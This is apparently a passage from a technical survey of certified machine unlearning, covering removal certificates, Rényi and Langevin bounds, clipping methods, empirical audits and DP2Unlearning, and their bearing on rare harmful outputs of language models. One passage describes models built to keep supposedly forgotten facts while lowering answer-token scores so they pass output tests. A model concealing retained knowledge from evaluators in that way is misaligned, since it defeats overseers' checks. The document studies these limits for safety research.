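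The size of g has a limit if no feature vector is longer than 1, no single example's gradient is longer than C, and the second derivative of the loss changes at a rate of at most γ. Δ is then at most 2C long. The penalty gives L′ a curvature of at least λ(n − 1), so the step is at most 2C/(λ(n − 1)) long, and the curvature changes by at most γ(n − 1) times that length. Together these give

|g| ≤ γ(n − 1) × (2C/(λ(n − 1)))² = 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1))

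For logistic regression, C is 1 and γ is about 0.096. With 100,001 examples, the limit on the gradient is about 0.04 at λ = 0.01 and 3.8 at λ = 0.001, so a penalty ten times weaker makes the limit a hundred times larger.

The direction of g depends on the removed example, so it can reveal something about that example. Random noise in the original training hides it. The developer draws a secret random vector b and adds the term b·w to the loss. Retraining on the retained data with this term would stop where the gradient of L′ equals −b. After the Newton step the gradient of L′ equals −(b − g), so the unlearned weights are the ones that retraining would have produced had it drawn b − g instead of b. Each b leads to exactly one minimum, and an observer can therefore tell the weights apart only as well as the observer can tell b from b − g. If m is the limit on |g| and the density of b is proportional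 to e^(−(ε/m)|b|), a shift by g changes that density by a factor of at most e^ε, and δ is 0. Normally distributed noise gives a certificate with a positive δ. (This sketch treats g as fixed. A full proof has to allow for its dependence on b.)

The noise has to be in the loss from the start, so a developer can't add this certificate to a model already trained without the noise. Each removal also leaves a residual gradient. These gradients add up, and once their total exceeds what the noise can hide, the developer must retrain.

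The argument applies only when the loss has a single minimum, which is not the case for neural networks. For networks, Guo and colleagues applied their mechanism only to the final linear layer, on top of features learned from public data or through differentially private training, so the features must have their own guarantee.

*The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) tested certified removal on a ResNet-18 image classifier that had learned five classes from 200 images each and had to forget half the images in one class. Across four accuracy measures, the classifier differed from the retrained model by an average of 10.1 percentage points after certified removal and 2.6 after the paper's own method, which has no certificate. Most of the 10.1-point gap came from a membership attack, a test that tries to recognize training images. The attack failed 58 per cent of the time after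 certified removal and 27 per cent of the time after retraining. These results don't contradict the proof for linear classifiers, because that proof doesn't extend to all the weights of such a network.

### A comparison with the retrained model only

The certificate guarantees that the unlearned model gives harmful answers about as often as a model retrained without the forget set. It does not compare the unlearned model with the base model. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer to some prompt in 1 sample per thousand, and retrained models do so in 0.8 per thousand on average. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, unlearned models must average between 0.72 and 0.88 per thousand, so the certificate rules out a large improvement over the base model.

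The harm rate can also rise above the base model's. If the forget set contains examples that taught the model to refuse, perhaps because their writers withdrew them, a retrained model refuses less often, and a certified algorithm has to reproduce this drop in refusals. Conversely, a model can fail certification by being too safe. Chourasia and Shah point out that replacing the model with a fixed, untrained one removes all trace of the deleted data but fails the definition, because anyone can distinguish it from a retrained model.

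Chourasia and Shah mainly object that the definition of Ginart and colleagues requires the forget set to be chosen independently of the trained model. A developer who unlearns to reduce harm would violate this requirement, because they would look for harmful answers in the trained model and then trace them to particular documents. In an example from Chourasia and Shah, the model is the sum of the records, and the database is either {−2, −1, 2} or {−2, 1, 2}. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The first database sums to −1 and is reduced to {2}, while the second sums to 1 and is reduced to {−2}. Each final output is exactly what retraining would give, but it reveals whether the deleted records included −1 or 1. Chourasia and Shah prove that their own deletion guarantee still holds when requests depend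 on the model, if training is also differentially private for the records that remain.

### From random weights to harmful answers

The certificate applies to the distribution of weights over training runs, but a user interacts with one fixed set of weights. To connect the two, fix a prompt and a harmful event E, and let h(w) be the probability that a model with weights w gives an output in E. Both h(U) and h(R) vary from run to run.

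Imagine running the whole process, from training to a single sampled answer. Given the weights, sampling works the same way for both models, so by data processing the answer inherits the inequality:

average of h(U) ≤ e^ε × average of h(R) + δ

This is an event bound, but for averages over all the training runs that could have happened.

For the released weights, the relevant question is how likely they are to exceed some harm threshold t. The weights with h(w) ≥ t form a set like any other, so

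P(h(U) ≥ t) ≤ e^ε P(h(R) ≥ t) + δ

If q is the average of h(R), Markov's inequality limits P(h(R) ≥ t) to q/t, so the right side is at most e^ε q/t + δ. With q = 10⁻⁷, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and t = 10⁻³, there is at most a 0.028 per cent chance that the released weights give the harmful answer at a rate of one sample per thousand or more.

Neither inequality limits h for a given set of weights. Suppose an unlearning algorithm behaves exactly like retraining, except that once in 100,000 runs it produces weights that give the harmful answer every time. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁵, yet a developer who gets those weights has a certified model with a harm rate of 100 per cent. Setting δ to 0 does not exclude this outcome. If one retraining run in ten million produced such weights, 2.7 unlearning runs in ten million could do so at ε = 1. Near access-freeness, by contrast, limits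 the answers of one finished model.

Choosing among several runs weakens the bound further. If the developer unlearns ten times with fresh randomness and releases the most capable result, the chance that the released weights exceed t can be up to ten times the limit for one run.

Even retraining a language model gives noticeably different results from run to run. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, using 45 combinations of model and random seed. For each combination, they built a reference by repeating the training without the facts to be forgotten. When they rebuilt the references, the loss on individual facts, relative to the original model's, shifted by up to 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile, a factor of 2.5 in probability. In one family of models, the figure was 2.92 nats, a factor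 of about 19. One retrained model is therefore a poor estimate of the average that the bound depends on.

A guarantee about weights also has an advantage over one about outputs, because it covers everything anyone does with the weights. S can be the set of all weights for which some prompt produces the harmful answer with probability at least t. It can also include all weights that become harmful after a certain amount of further fine-tuning. The same ε and δ apply in both cases, with no extra factor for the number of prompts. But the guarantee is useful only if retrained models rarely fall in S. If almost every large model has some prompt that defeats its refusals, the probability that a retrained model falls in S is close to 1, and the limit has no effect.

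Testing only a model's outputs does not provide such coverage. Yang and Yeung built models that still contained the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, but lowered the scores of the answer tokens by a fixed amount. These models passed all the output tests in 12 of the 45 cases. Anyone with the weights could see the lowered scores.

### How δ limits protection against rare answers

As in the KL version of near access-freeness, the δ term does not shrink for rarer answers. Suppose retrained models give a harmful answer with an average probability of 10⁻⁷. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit for unlearned models is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁵, or about 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred times the retrained rate and comes almost entirely from δ. The table gives the limit at ε = 1 for three values of δ.

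| Average probability after retraining | δ = 0 | δ = 10⁻⁸ | δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

For answers much rarer than δ, lowering ε barely reduces the limit. Even at ε = 0, the limit in the last row and column would still be 10⁻⁵.

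Where the proof relies on normally distributed noise, reducing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ requires only about 26 per cent more noise for the same ε, because the noise in the standard formula grows with √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), which rises from 4.8 to 6.1. A Rényi guarantee of finite order also converts into an (ε, δ) guarantee for any δ, with a larger ε for a smaller δ. A developer concerned about rare harmful answers can therefore choose a δ well below the rate that matters, but a δ chosen to protect personal records may be far too large for this purpose.

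### Removing data without removing a capability

A retrained model may have learned the harmful answer from other data, so even perfect unlearning, with ε and δ both 0, can leave a capability intact. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, Hsu and colleagues used half the images of one class as the forget set. A model retrained without those images still classified 90.5 per cent of them correctly, because it had learned the class from the other half.

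Sarmasarkar and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, show that an unlearned model's accuracy on the forgotten images depends heavily on the remaining data. When they removed a random tenth of the training images, most of the unlearned models still classified about 59 per cent of the removed images correctly, slightly more than for new images. When they instead removed a tenth whose classes were largely separate from those of the retained images, the figure was under 3 per cent.

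Certification does not help the developer find all the documents that teach a dangerous skill. If the developer finds 190 of 200, the certificate compares the unlearned model with one that was still trained on the other ten.

Invented facts avoid this problem in research, since no other data can teach them. Even with invented facts, Yang and Yeung found that a common test of unlearning misses much of what a model retains. The test measures the KL divergence of an unlearned model from a retrained one on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung took models that did well on this test and tried them on new paraphrases of the unlearned facts. Their loss was on average 2.82 nats lower than that of a model that had never learned the facts, so they assigned the facts at least 17 times the probability.

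### Residual knowledge under perturbed inputs

Hsu and colleagues studied a similar effect in image classifiers. They make many copies of an image from the forget set, each altered too slightly for a person to notice. They then divide the share of copies that the unlearned model classifies correctly by the share that a retrained model classifies correctly. A ratio above 1 indicates what they call residual knowledge. On CIFAR-10, with alterations of size 0.03, over 7 per cent of the forgotten images showed it.

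They also present this as a weakness of certified unlearning, because indistinguishability does not readily extend to altered inputs. That is right for a single pair of models, but the certificate does cover altered inputs when probabilities are taken over training runs. For any altered copy chosen in advance, the probability that an unlearned model recognizes it is at most e^ε times the probability that a retrained model does, plus δ. The ratio compares one unlearned model with one retrained model, and two retrained models would also disagree on some altered copies. The 7 per cent is therefore evidence of failed unlearning only if it exceeds the figure for a pair of retrained models.

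They also prove a theorem that some disagreement is "inevitable". For inputs with many dimensions, the theorem gives a lower limit close to 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)) on the probability of disagreement near a given input. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is about three in 100,000. The theorem also assumes that the two models disagree on at least half of all possible inputs, most of which look nothing like real images. The experiments are better evidence that residual knowledge matters in practice.

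The proposed remedy, RURK, fine-tunes the model to do badly on altered copies of the forgotten images while preserving its accuracy on retained ones. Its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.6 per cent, compared with 93.3 for retraining. RURK models also needed more than 30 passes through the forgotten images to learn them as well as the original model had, compared with about 17 for retrained models. NegGrad+, a simpler method that trains toward the retained images and away from the forgotten ones, needed only one pass, though it scored almost as well as RURK on the accuracy measures.

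It would be desirable for an unlearned model to relearn a harmful capability more slowly than a retrained model, but the definition of certified unlearning treats this as a defect because it helps an observer tell the two models apart. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge the tension. Protecting against larger alterations makes the loss less smooth, so existing proofs for noisy training can guarantee only a larger ε.

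### Auditing whether unlearning algorithms deliver

Membership attacks are the usual way to test unlearning, but their raw success rates mislead because an attack can appear to succeed even against a model retrained without the forget set. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, correct for this with a game. An attacker receives an unlearned model and data from either the forget set or a test set, and guesses which set the data came from. The score is the difference between the attacker's answers in the two cases, averaged over all ways of dividing the data. Because every example then appears equally often in both sets, any bias in the attack cancels and retraining scores exactly zero.

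Sarmasarkar and colleagues go further and use an attack's success rate to set a lower limit on ε. Their auditor randomly chooses half of a pool of candidate batches, trains a model on that half and the retained data, then has the algorithm unlearn the chosen half. An attacker then guesses which batches were chosen. The attacker has the final model and knows the starting weights and the order of the training data. With perfect unlearning, about half the guesses would be right. If δ is 0, each value of ε implies a maximum success rate, so a higher observed rate rules out that ε at 95 per cent confidence.

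They tested several algorithms on an image classifier for CIFAR-100 and on a model that predicts Shakespeare's text character by character. The table gives the lower bounds on ε for three algorithms that have no valid certificate in this setting.

| Algorithm | CIFAR-100, random forget set | CIFAR-100, mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
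| Training away from the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The Hessian-based update, a relative of certified removal, is a Newton-style step with added noise. Its proof assumes a convex loss, and the audit found its largest leak when this update was used on a network with a non-convex loss. Two algorithms with proofs that hold for neural networks did much better. One is model clipping, which combines noisy training steps with a limit on the size of the weights. The audit's lower limit on ε for model clipping stayed near 0 even when the certified ε was as high as 100,000. The other, rewind-to-delete, also passed the audit.

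The contrast comes partly from the test. For the uncertified algorithms on CIFAR-100, the pool had 4,500 single images. For model clipping it had six batches of 750 images, because single images gave the attacker too little information. There are only 20 ways to choose half of six batches. By the auditors' theorem, even 100 runs with every guess correct would establish an ε of at most about 3.2, so this test could not have produced a figure like 80. The near-zero results do still show that the attacker learned almost nothing.

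Sarmasarkar and colleagues examined this slack on simple convex problems, where they could attack the weights directly. The gap between the certified ε and the audited lower limit varied widely. For a one-parameter model with a cubic loss, the lower limit was 0.39 at a certified ε of 1 and 2.5 at a certified ε of 10. For linear regression with noise added to the finished weights, the lower limit was 0.29 at a certified ε of 5 and 1.47 at 50, and for a logistic loss it was 0.

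The audit can't test δ, the term that dominates for rare harmful answers. The theorem behind the audit assumes δ = 0, and a failure that occurs in one of every 100,000 training runs would almost certainly not appear in 100 runs.

A large ε doesn't prove that a capability survives, either. When the forgotten images came from mostly separate classes, unlearned models classified fewer than 3 per cent of them correctly, yet the lower limit on ε for fine-tuning was 84. The attacker uses the exact probability that a model gives to the right label, which can clearly reveal that the model was trained on an image even when its top choice is wrong.

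## Unlearning by noisy training with a Rényi guarantee

The guarantee for certified removal's Newton step has no valid proof for neural networks, so later methods replace the step with more training. The developer continues gradient descent on the retained data and adds Gaussian noise to the weights at each step. The proof bounds the Rényi divergence between the resulting model and a retrained one.

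*Langevin Unlearning* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024) says a method achieves (α, ε)-Rényi unlearning if the Rényi divergence of order α between the unlearned and the retrained weights is at most ε in both directions. The event bound on harmful answers needs only the divergence of the unlearned weights from the retrained ones. As with other certificates for weights, the probabilities are averages over training runs, and the limit also applies to sampled answers.

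### The formula for normal noise

Normal noise leaves the max-divergence infinite, but Mironov's formula for its Rényi divergence gives a finite value at every order. To derive the formula, suppose that without noise, unlearning and retraining would end at two points a distance d apart, and that both then receive noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Only the direction from one point to the other matters, since the noise in all other directions cancels from the ratio. Put the retrained point at 0 and the unlearned point at d. The density ratio at x is then

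e^(xd/σ² − d²/(2σ²))

The average of e^(sx) over the noise around 0 is e^(s²σ²/2). With s = αd/σ², the average α-th power of the density ratio is therefore

e^(α²d²/(2σ²) − αd²/(2σ²)) = e^(α(α−1)d²/(2σ²))

Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives

D_α = α × d²/(2σ²)

Doubling the noise's standard deviation σ cuts the divergence to a quarter. To bound the divergence, the developer also has to limit d, which clipping does. If the weight vector is longer than C, the developer shrinks it to length C. Any two clipped vectors are then at most 2C apart, so D_α is at most 2αC²/σ².

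*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) uses this simple method, called output perturbation, as a baseline. The method needs a lot of noise. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the paper's formula gives a σ of 9.7 times C in every coordinate. In a network with 20,000 weights, the noise vector is then about 1,400 times as long as the clipped weight vector.

Spreading the noise over many training steps can reduce the amount needed. Another advantage of Rényi divergence here is that the divergences of successive noisy steps add up, for the same reason that limits on successive tokens add up in decoding.

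### How further training shrinks the divergence

On a bowl-shaped loss, a gradient step brings any two starting points closer together by some factor c below 1. If each of K steps also adds noise with standard deviation s, the divergence for a quadratic loss is exactly

D_α = α × c^(2K) d² / (2s² × (1 + c² + … + c^(2(K−1))))

With c = 0.9 and noise as large as the starting distance (s = d), the Rényi divergence at order 32 is 13 nats after one step, 0.42 after ten and 0.046 after twenty. It falls because training on the retained data brings the two models closer together, while the noise masks the remaining difference between them.

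*Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), a companion to *Langevin Unlearning*, proves a bound of this kind for training in small batches. The divergence falls by a factor of c² with each batch, so one pass through the data in ten batches reduces it by a factor of c^20.

In a neural network, two nearby points can lie on opposite sides of a ridge in the loss, and gradient steps then drive them apart. The proofs for networks deal with this in two ways.

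### Langevin Unlearning

Langevin dynamics models a particle that a force pushes while random collisions jostle it. Chien and colleagues train a model the same way. Each step moves the weights down the gradient, adds noise with variance 2ησ², where η is the step size, and pulls the weights back if they have left a ball of radius R. They prove that, even for a non-convex loss, the distribution of the weights converges to a single limit that depends only on the data. To unlearn, the developer removes the forget set from the loss and continues the same procedure, so the distribution moves from the limit for all the data toward the limit for the retained data.

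The number of steps depends on how far apart the two limits are. Suppose the loss has a curvature of at least m in every direction, no example's gradient is longer than M, and the developer removes S of n records. The starting divergence is then at most

ε₀ = 4αS²M²/(mσ²n²)

With M = 1, m = 0.01, σ = 0.03 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.14 nats at order 32 for one record and about 1,400 nats for 100 records, before any unlearning step.

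Each unlearning step then multiplies the divergence by about e^(−2ηm/α) at best. Because the decline is exponential, a starting divergence 10,000 times larger adds only a fixed number of steps. But α divides the exponent, so the same proportional reduction takes 16 times as many steps at order 32 as at order 2. This is a drawback for rare events, where a useful bound requires a high order.

Chien and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression models that distinguished the digits 3 and 8 in MNIST, with 11,982 training images, and classified CIFAR-10 images from features computed by a public ResNet-18. One unlearning step was enough to remove one image with an ε between 0.1 and 5, with about the same accuracy as retraining. Removing 100 images at ε = 1 took up to about 2,500 steps, compared with 10,000 for retraining. Even a model whose noise gave a starting ε of about 100 could reach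 an ε of 1 efficiently.

The saving of at least three quarters depends on how retraining was set up. The researchers ran it for a fixed 10,000 steps to make sure it converged and started it far from the solution, at random weights with a mean of 1,000. Retraining would take less computation if it started closer or stopped earlier.

They also compared their method with Neel and colleagues' Descent-to-Delete, which takes gradient steps without noise and then adds noise to the final weights. Langevin Unlearning needed 40 per cent fewer steps when it removed images in groups of 20, but it could need more in groups of five. The bound for each new request uses the bound for the previous one at twice the order, so handling many small requests takes a lot of computation. The developer also has to fix the noise level before training. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run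 Performance Guarantees* (2026), which uses both methods as baselines, adjusts the noise in Descent-to-Delete to the size of each request but keeps it constant in Langevin Unlearning.

The theorem holds for neural networks, but its constants are too large to be useful. The guaranteed rate of decline depends on a "log-Sobolev constant", which measures how slowly the influence of the starting point fades during noisy training. The general bound on this constant contains the factor e^(4(R+ηM)²/(2ησ²)). With R = 1, M = 1, η = 0.01 and σ = 0.03, that factor has about 98,000 digits, and the number of steps needed for a guarantee grows with it. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too loose for practice, which is why they tested only logistic regression.

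### Clipping instead of assumptions about the loss

Koloskova and colleagues' method doesn't need such constants. It works however the model was trained, even without noise, and doesn't require a known limit on the curvature of the loss. In the version with gradient clipping, the developer clips the weights to length C₀ and then takes T steps on the retained data. Each step clips the gradient to length C₁, moves the weights by γ times the clipped gradient and adds noise with standard deviation σ.

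Two runs of this procedure start at most 2C₀ apart. Their clipped gradients differ by at most 2C₁, so each step can widen the gap by at most 2γC₁, and the noise must hide a total of at most 2(C₀ + γC₁T). The proof lets each step's noise hide an equal share. By the formula for normal noise, one share costs α/(2σ²) times its square, and T shares together cost

D_α ≤ 2α(C₀ + γC₁T)²/(Tσ²)

With more steps, each step has to account for a smaller share of the gap, but the gradients can also widen the gap at each step. The best number of steps is C₀/(γC₁), which is 200 when C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10 and γ = 0.01. By the paper's simplified formulas, the noise in each of those steps is about a seventh of what output perturbation needs.

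The version with model clipping shortens the whole weight vector at every step and then adds noise. Its proof works directly with δ. If the noise in each coordinate is twice the clipping length, every step at ε = 1 multiplies δ by about 0.13. Six steps bring δ below 10⁻⁵ and twelve bring it below 10⁻¹⁰, so reaching a δ small enough for rare harmful answers takes only a few more steps than reaching a conventional one.

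The experiments used a network with about 4,000 weights on MNIST and one with 20,000 on CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random tenth of the data, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Unlearning took fewer than 100 noisy steps, followed by fine-tuning on the retained data without noise. The table shows how many passes through the CIFAR-10 data each method needed to reach a given accuracy.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Output perturbation | Gradient clipping | Model clipping |
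|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 | 24 |

The saving over retraining shrank from as much as half at 30 per cent accuracy to about a fifth at 50 per cent. It was smaller still when the researchers put a three-layer network on top of a public ResNet-18 and unlearned only those layers. There, gradient clipping reached 85 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10 per cent sooner than retraining, and 60 per cent on CIFAR-100 in 32 passes instead of 34.

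In a CIFAR-10 run plotted in the paper, the noisy steps cut accuracy almost to zero, and about one pass of fine-tuning then raised it above that of retraining. Koloskova and colleagues infer that useful information from the original training survives the noise, but their own theorem implies that little of it can. The theorem allows any training algorithm, so it also covers a hypothetical one that returns untrained weights whenever the forget set is missing. The noisy steps therefore give nearly indistinguishable results whether they start from the trained model or from an untrained one. If the unlearned model almost always reaches 40 per cent accuracy within ten passes, an untrained model put through the same noisy steps and fine-tuning must do so at least 37 per cent of the time. Some of the saving over retraining may thus come from the noisy steps producing better starting weights than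 the usual random ones. Comparing the unlearned model with such an untrained one would show whether it does.

Langevin Unlearning keeps more of the original training because its proof uses the fact that removing a few records barely changes a model trained with noise. Koloskova and colleagues drop the assumptions behind that fact and so can't use it, which means their noise has to be large enough to hide the difference between any two models within the clipping length. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) tries to limit the loss of accuracy by adding noise to one subspace of the weights at a time.

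### Less noise for easy records and public data

Noise set for the worst possible record is more than most records need. With normal noise, a record that moves the weights a tenth as far as the worst case needs only a tenth of the noise for the same divergence. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) therefore sets the noise according to the record that the developer removes. Unlearning again consists of noisy training steps on the retained data. According to the paper, this is worthwhile only if it takes far fewer steps than the original training.

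*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) proves that noise fitted to the retained data is enough for an unlearning certificate. Differential privacy must protect every possible dataset, whereas an unlearning certificate compares two models that share one known retained set. In Descent-to-Delete and a Newton update, this approach replaces a worst-case limit on curvature with one computed from the data, and it improved accuracy under the same certificate.

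These savings may be smallest for the data that matters most to safety. A document that is the only source of a dangerous skill probably changes the model more than one of a thousand similar documents does. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) found a similar pattern when it applied Langevin Unlearning to GPT-2, a small language model. Membership attacks identified unusual records much more easily than randomly chosen ones. Unlearning lowered the noisily trained model's highest leakage scores by only 0.6 to 9 per cent.

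Including training data that nobody will ask to remove can also reduce the noise needed. According to *Unlearning with Asymmetric Sources* (2026), public data makes Langevin Unlearning more efficient without extra noise, although accuracy can suffer if the public and private data differ greatly. The bound of Chien and colleagues suggests why public data helps: the starting divergence is inversely proportional to the square of n, so adding nine public records for every private one reduces it by a factor of 100. Exempting public data from removal is reasonable for privacy but may not be for dangerous knowledge, since the documents a developer wants to remove could themselves be public web pages.

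### What conversion to ε and δ loses

Chien and colleagues convert their Rényi guarantees into the usual (ε, δ) form before reporting them, and Koloskova and colleagues do the same for gradient clipping. The standard conversion, from Mironov, follows from the event bound. With D the Rényi divergence, P the unlearned model and Q the retrained one, that bound is

P(E) ≤ e^D Q(E) × (e^D Q(E))^(−1/α)

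If the right side is at least δ, its last factor is at most δ^(−1/(α−1)), and so

P(E) ≤ e^ε Q(E), with ε = D + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

If the right side is below δ, then P(E) is also below δ. The conversion keeps only this bound and discards everything else the Rényi guarantee established about rarer events.

If the divergence is 0.5 nats at order 32, the conversion at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives an ε of 0.5 + 11.5/31, or about 0.87. The table compares the resulting limits with those from applying the event bound directly.

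| Average probability after retraining | Event bound, applied directly | Converted with δ = 10⁻⁵ | Converted with δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

If retrained models give a harmful answer once in ten million samples, the direct bound limits the unlearned model to 2.7 times that rate, while the conventional conversion to (ε, δ) allows about 100 times. Lowering δ to 10⁻¹⁰ closes most of this gap but raises ε to about 1.24. Koloskova and colleagues use a more precise conversion, which lowers ε but keeps the δ term.

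Chien and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of training records, which is about 8 × 10⁻⁵ for their MNIST task and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for CIFAR-10. Someone who wants to limit rare harmful answers should instead ask for the Rényi divergences, which the proof already computes, preferably at several orders.

### Obstacles in large language models

The most basic obstacle is the amount of noise required. For a divergence of 0.5 nats at order 32, σ must be 5.7 times the distance d between the unlearned and retrained weights. The noise is added to every weight, so its length grows with the square root of the number of weights, reaching about 470,000 times d in a model with 7 billion weights. Keeping the noise shorter than a tenth of the weight vector would require d to be less than about a five-millionth of that vector's length. Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like differential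 privacy in general, becomes harder to use as models grow.

Freezing most of the network and unlearning only the last layers kept the noise manageable in the ResNet experiments. The certificate still covered the whole network because the frozen part was trained on public data outside the forget set. A language model's harmful knowledge usually comes from pretraining, which updates all its weights, so a developer could not treat any large part of the model as free of it.

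The constants are also unknown. Langevin Unlearning requires a limit on how sharply the loss can curve and assumes that training has converged. Koloskova and colleagues note that this limit is hard to compute for a modern network. Rewind-to-delete, another method for networks, needs noise that grows exponentially with the same limit. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, says that most unlearning theory still concerns convex losses and models with few parameters, and that it remains poorly understood whether most methods can be certified.

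The forget set is another problem, because nobody has a complete list of the documents that teach a dangerous skill. With clipping, the noise hides the difference between any two starting models, so the certificate covers everything absent from the retained data, whether or not the developer has listed it. The developer would then have to check the retained data instead of finding every document to remove. But so much noise would erase most of what a language model had learned, and relearning it would take a corpus almost as large as the original.

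*Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024) adds that researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of unlearning for language models. Most papers define their goal only through the test set they use.

### DP2Unlearning

Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, tried to guarantee unlearning in language models by protecting the data before anyone asks to remove it. The developer trains a base model with differential privacy and stores it, then fine-tunes a copy on the unprotected data and releases that copy. When a removal request arrives, the developer discards the released copy and fine-tunes the stored model on only the retained data.

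The guarantee holds because the forget set influenced only the stored model, which is differentially private, and later steps that don't use the forget set can't weaken that protection. The unlearned model therefore has the same ε and δ as the stored one. The reference model goes through both stages without the forget set and may be less capable than an ordinarily retrained model.

The researchers protected the first stage in two ways. One was DP-SGD, the standard method, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise. The other replaced revealing words, mostly noun phrases, with randomly chosen words of similar meaning. They tested values of ε from 0.5 to 100 and recommended 1.

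However, an ε of 1 applies to only one record. The experiments used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and removed 40 to 400 of these records (1 to 10 per cent). Under the usual rule for groups, a limit of 1 nat per record becomes 40 nats for 40 records, which allows an output's probability to change by a factor of about 2 × 10^17. For DP-SGD, the rule also multiplies δ by 40 times that factor, so the guarantee limits nothing unless the original δ was below about 10⁻¹⁹.

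Koloskova and colleagues tested DP-SGD on CIFAR-100 with enough noise to cover the whole forget set. DP-SGD never exceeded 20 per cent accuracy, even at ε = 50, while their own method reached 60 per cent at ε = 1.

The guarantee from word replacement also weakens with each word replaced, as Al Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge. At ε = 1 per word, a document with 20 replaced words has a limit of 20 nats. The proof covers only the replaced words, so two documents that differ in other words remain fully distinguishable. In dangerous instructions, the order of the steps and the verbs that describe them may matter as much as the nouns.

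The measured results, which the table gives for ε = 1, were much better than these guarantees. Utility combines nine scores on the retained data and on general questions, measured after removing 5 per cent of the data. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model's answers about the forgotten authors with those of a retrained model. The researchers count any value above 0.05 as forgetting.

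| Model and method | Utility | Forget quality, 5% removed | Forget quality, 10% removed | Minutes per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5B, retrained | 0.538 | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| Phi-1.5B, DP-SGD | 0.512 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 17 |
| Phi-1.5B, word replacement | 0.522 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 17 |
| Llama2-7B, retrained | 0.571 | 1 | 1 | 96 |
| Llama2-7B, word replacement | 0.532 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 45 |

Utility fell by 3 to 7 per cent, and each request took about half as long as retraining. Four methods without guarantees, such as training away from the forget set, had forget qualities far below 0.05 at these sizes. Preparation took longer than ordinary training, by about 33 minutes for Phi with word replacement and 63 for Llama2, so the method would make up the extra time by the third request for Phi and the second for Llama2. The researchers did not run DP-SGD on Llama2 because it required too many computing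 resources.

A high p-value means only that the test found no difference. The protected stage seems to have taught the two pre-trained models little about the invented authors, which could explain this result. On a measure of overlap with the correct answers, Phi scored 0.45 before that stage and 0.42 after it, compared with 1.00 after ordinary training. A model that never learned the facts it is meant to forget will pass a test of forgetting whatever its ε. This would also explain why the results with DP-SGD hardly changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 100, although Al Mahmud and colleagues credit the clipping and controlled noise. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything that Phi or Llama2 learned in pretraining, where most dangerous knowledge would come from. Covering it would mean running the protected stage on the whole pretraining corpus, and Al Mahmud and colleagues lacked the resources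 to train a language model from scratch.

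## Measuring the divergence or the harmful outputs themselves

Most updates to language models come with no usable guarantee about how much they can raise the probability of harmful outputs, so developers have to measure the change. They can estimate the divergence of the updated model from the base model, which would limit the increase for every kind of harmful output at once, or estimate how often each model gives a particular kind of harmful answer. Both estimates rely on samples, which rarely contain the outputs that matter most.

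### An output that 10,000 samples miss

Suppose an update makes one output about a million times as likely, raising its probability from 10⁻¹² to about 10⁻⁶ and taking the added probability evenly from all other outputs. The developer draws 10,000 answers from the updated model, computes the density ratio of each, and estimates three divergences from these ratios.

| Divergence | True value, in nats | Estimate if the samples miss the output | Estimate if one sample hits it |
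|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.000013 | −0.000001 | 0.0014 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.69 | −0.000001 | 4.6 |
| Max-divergence | 13.8 | −0.000001 | 13.8 |

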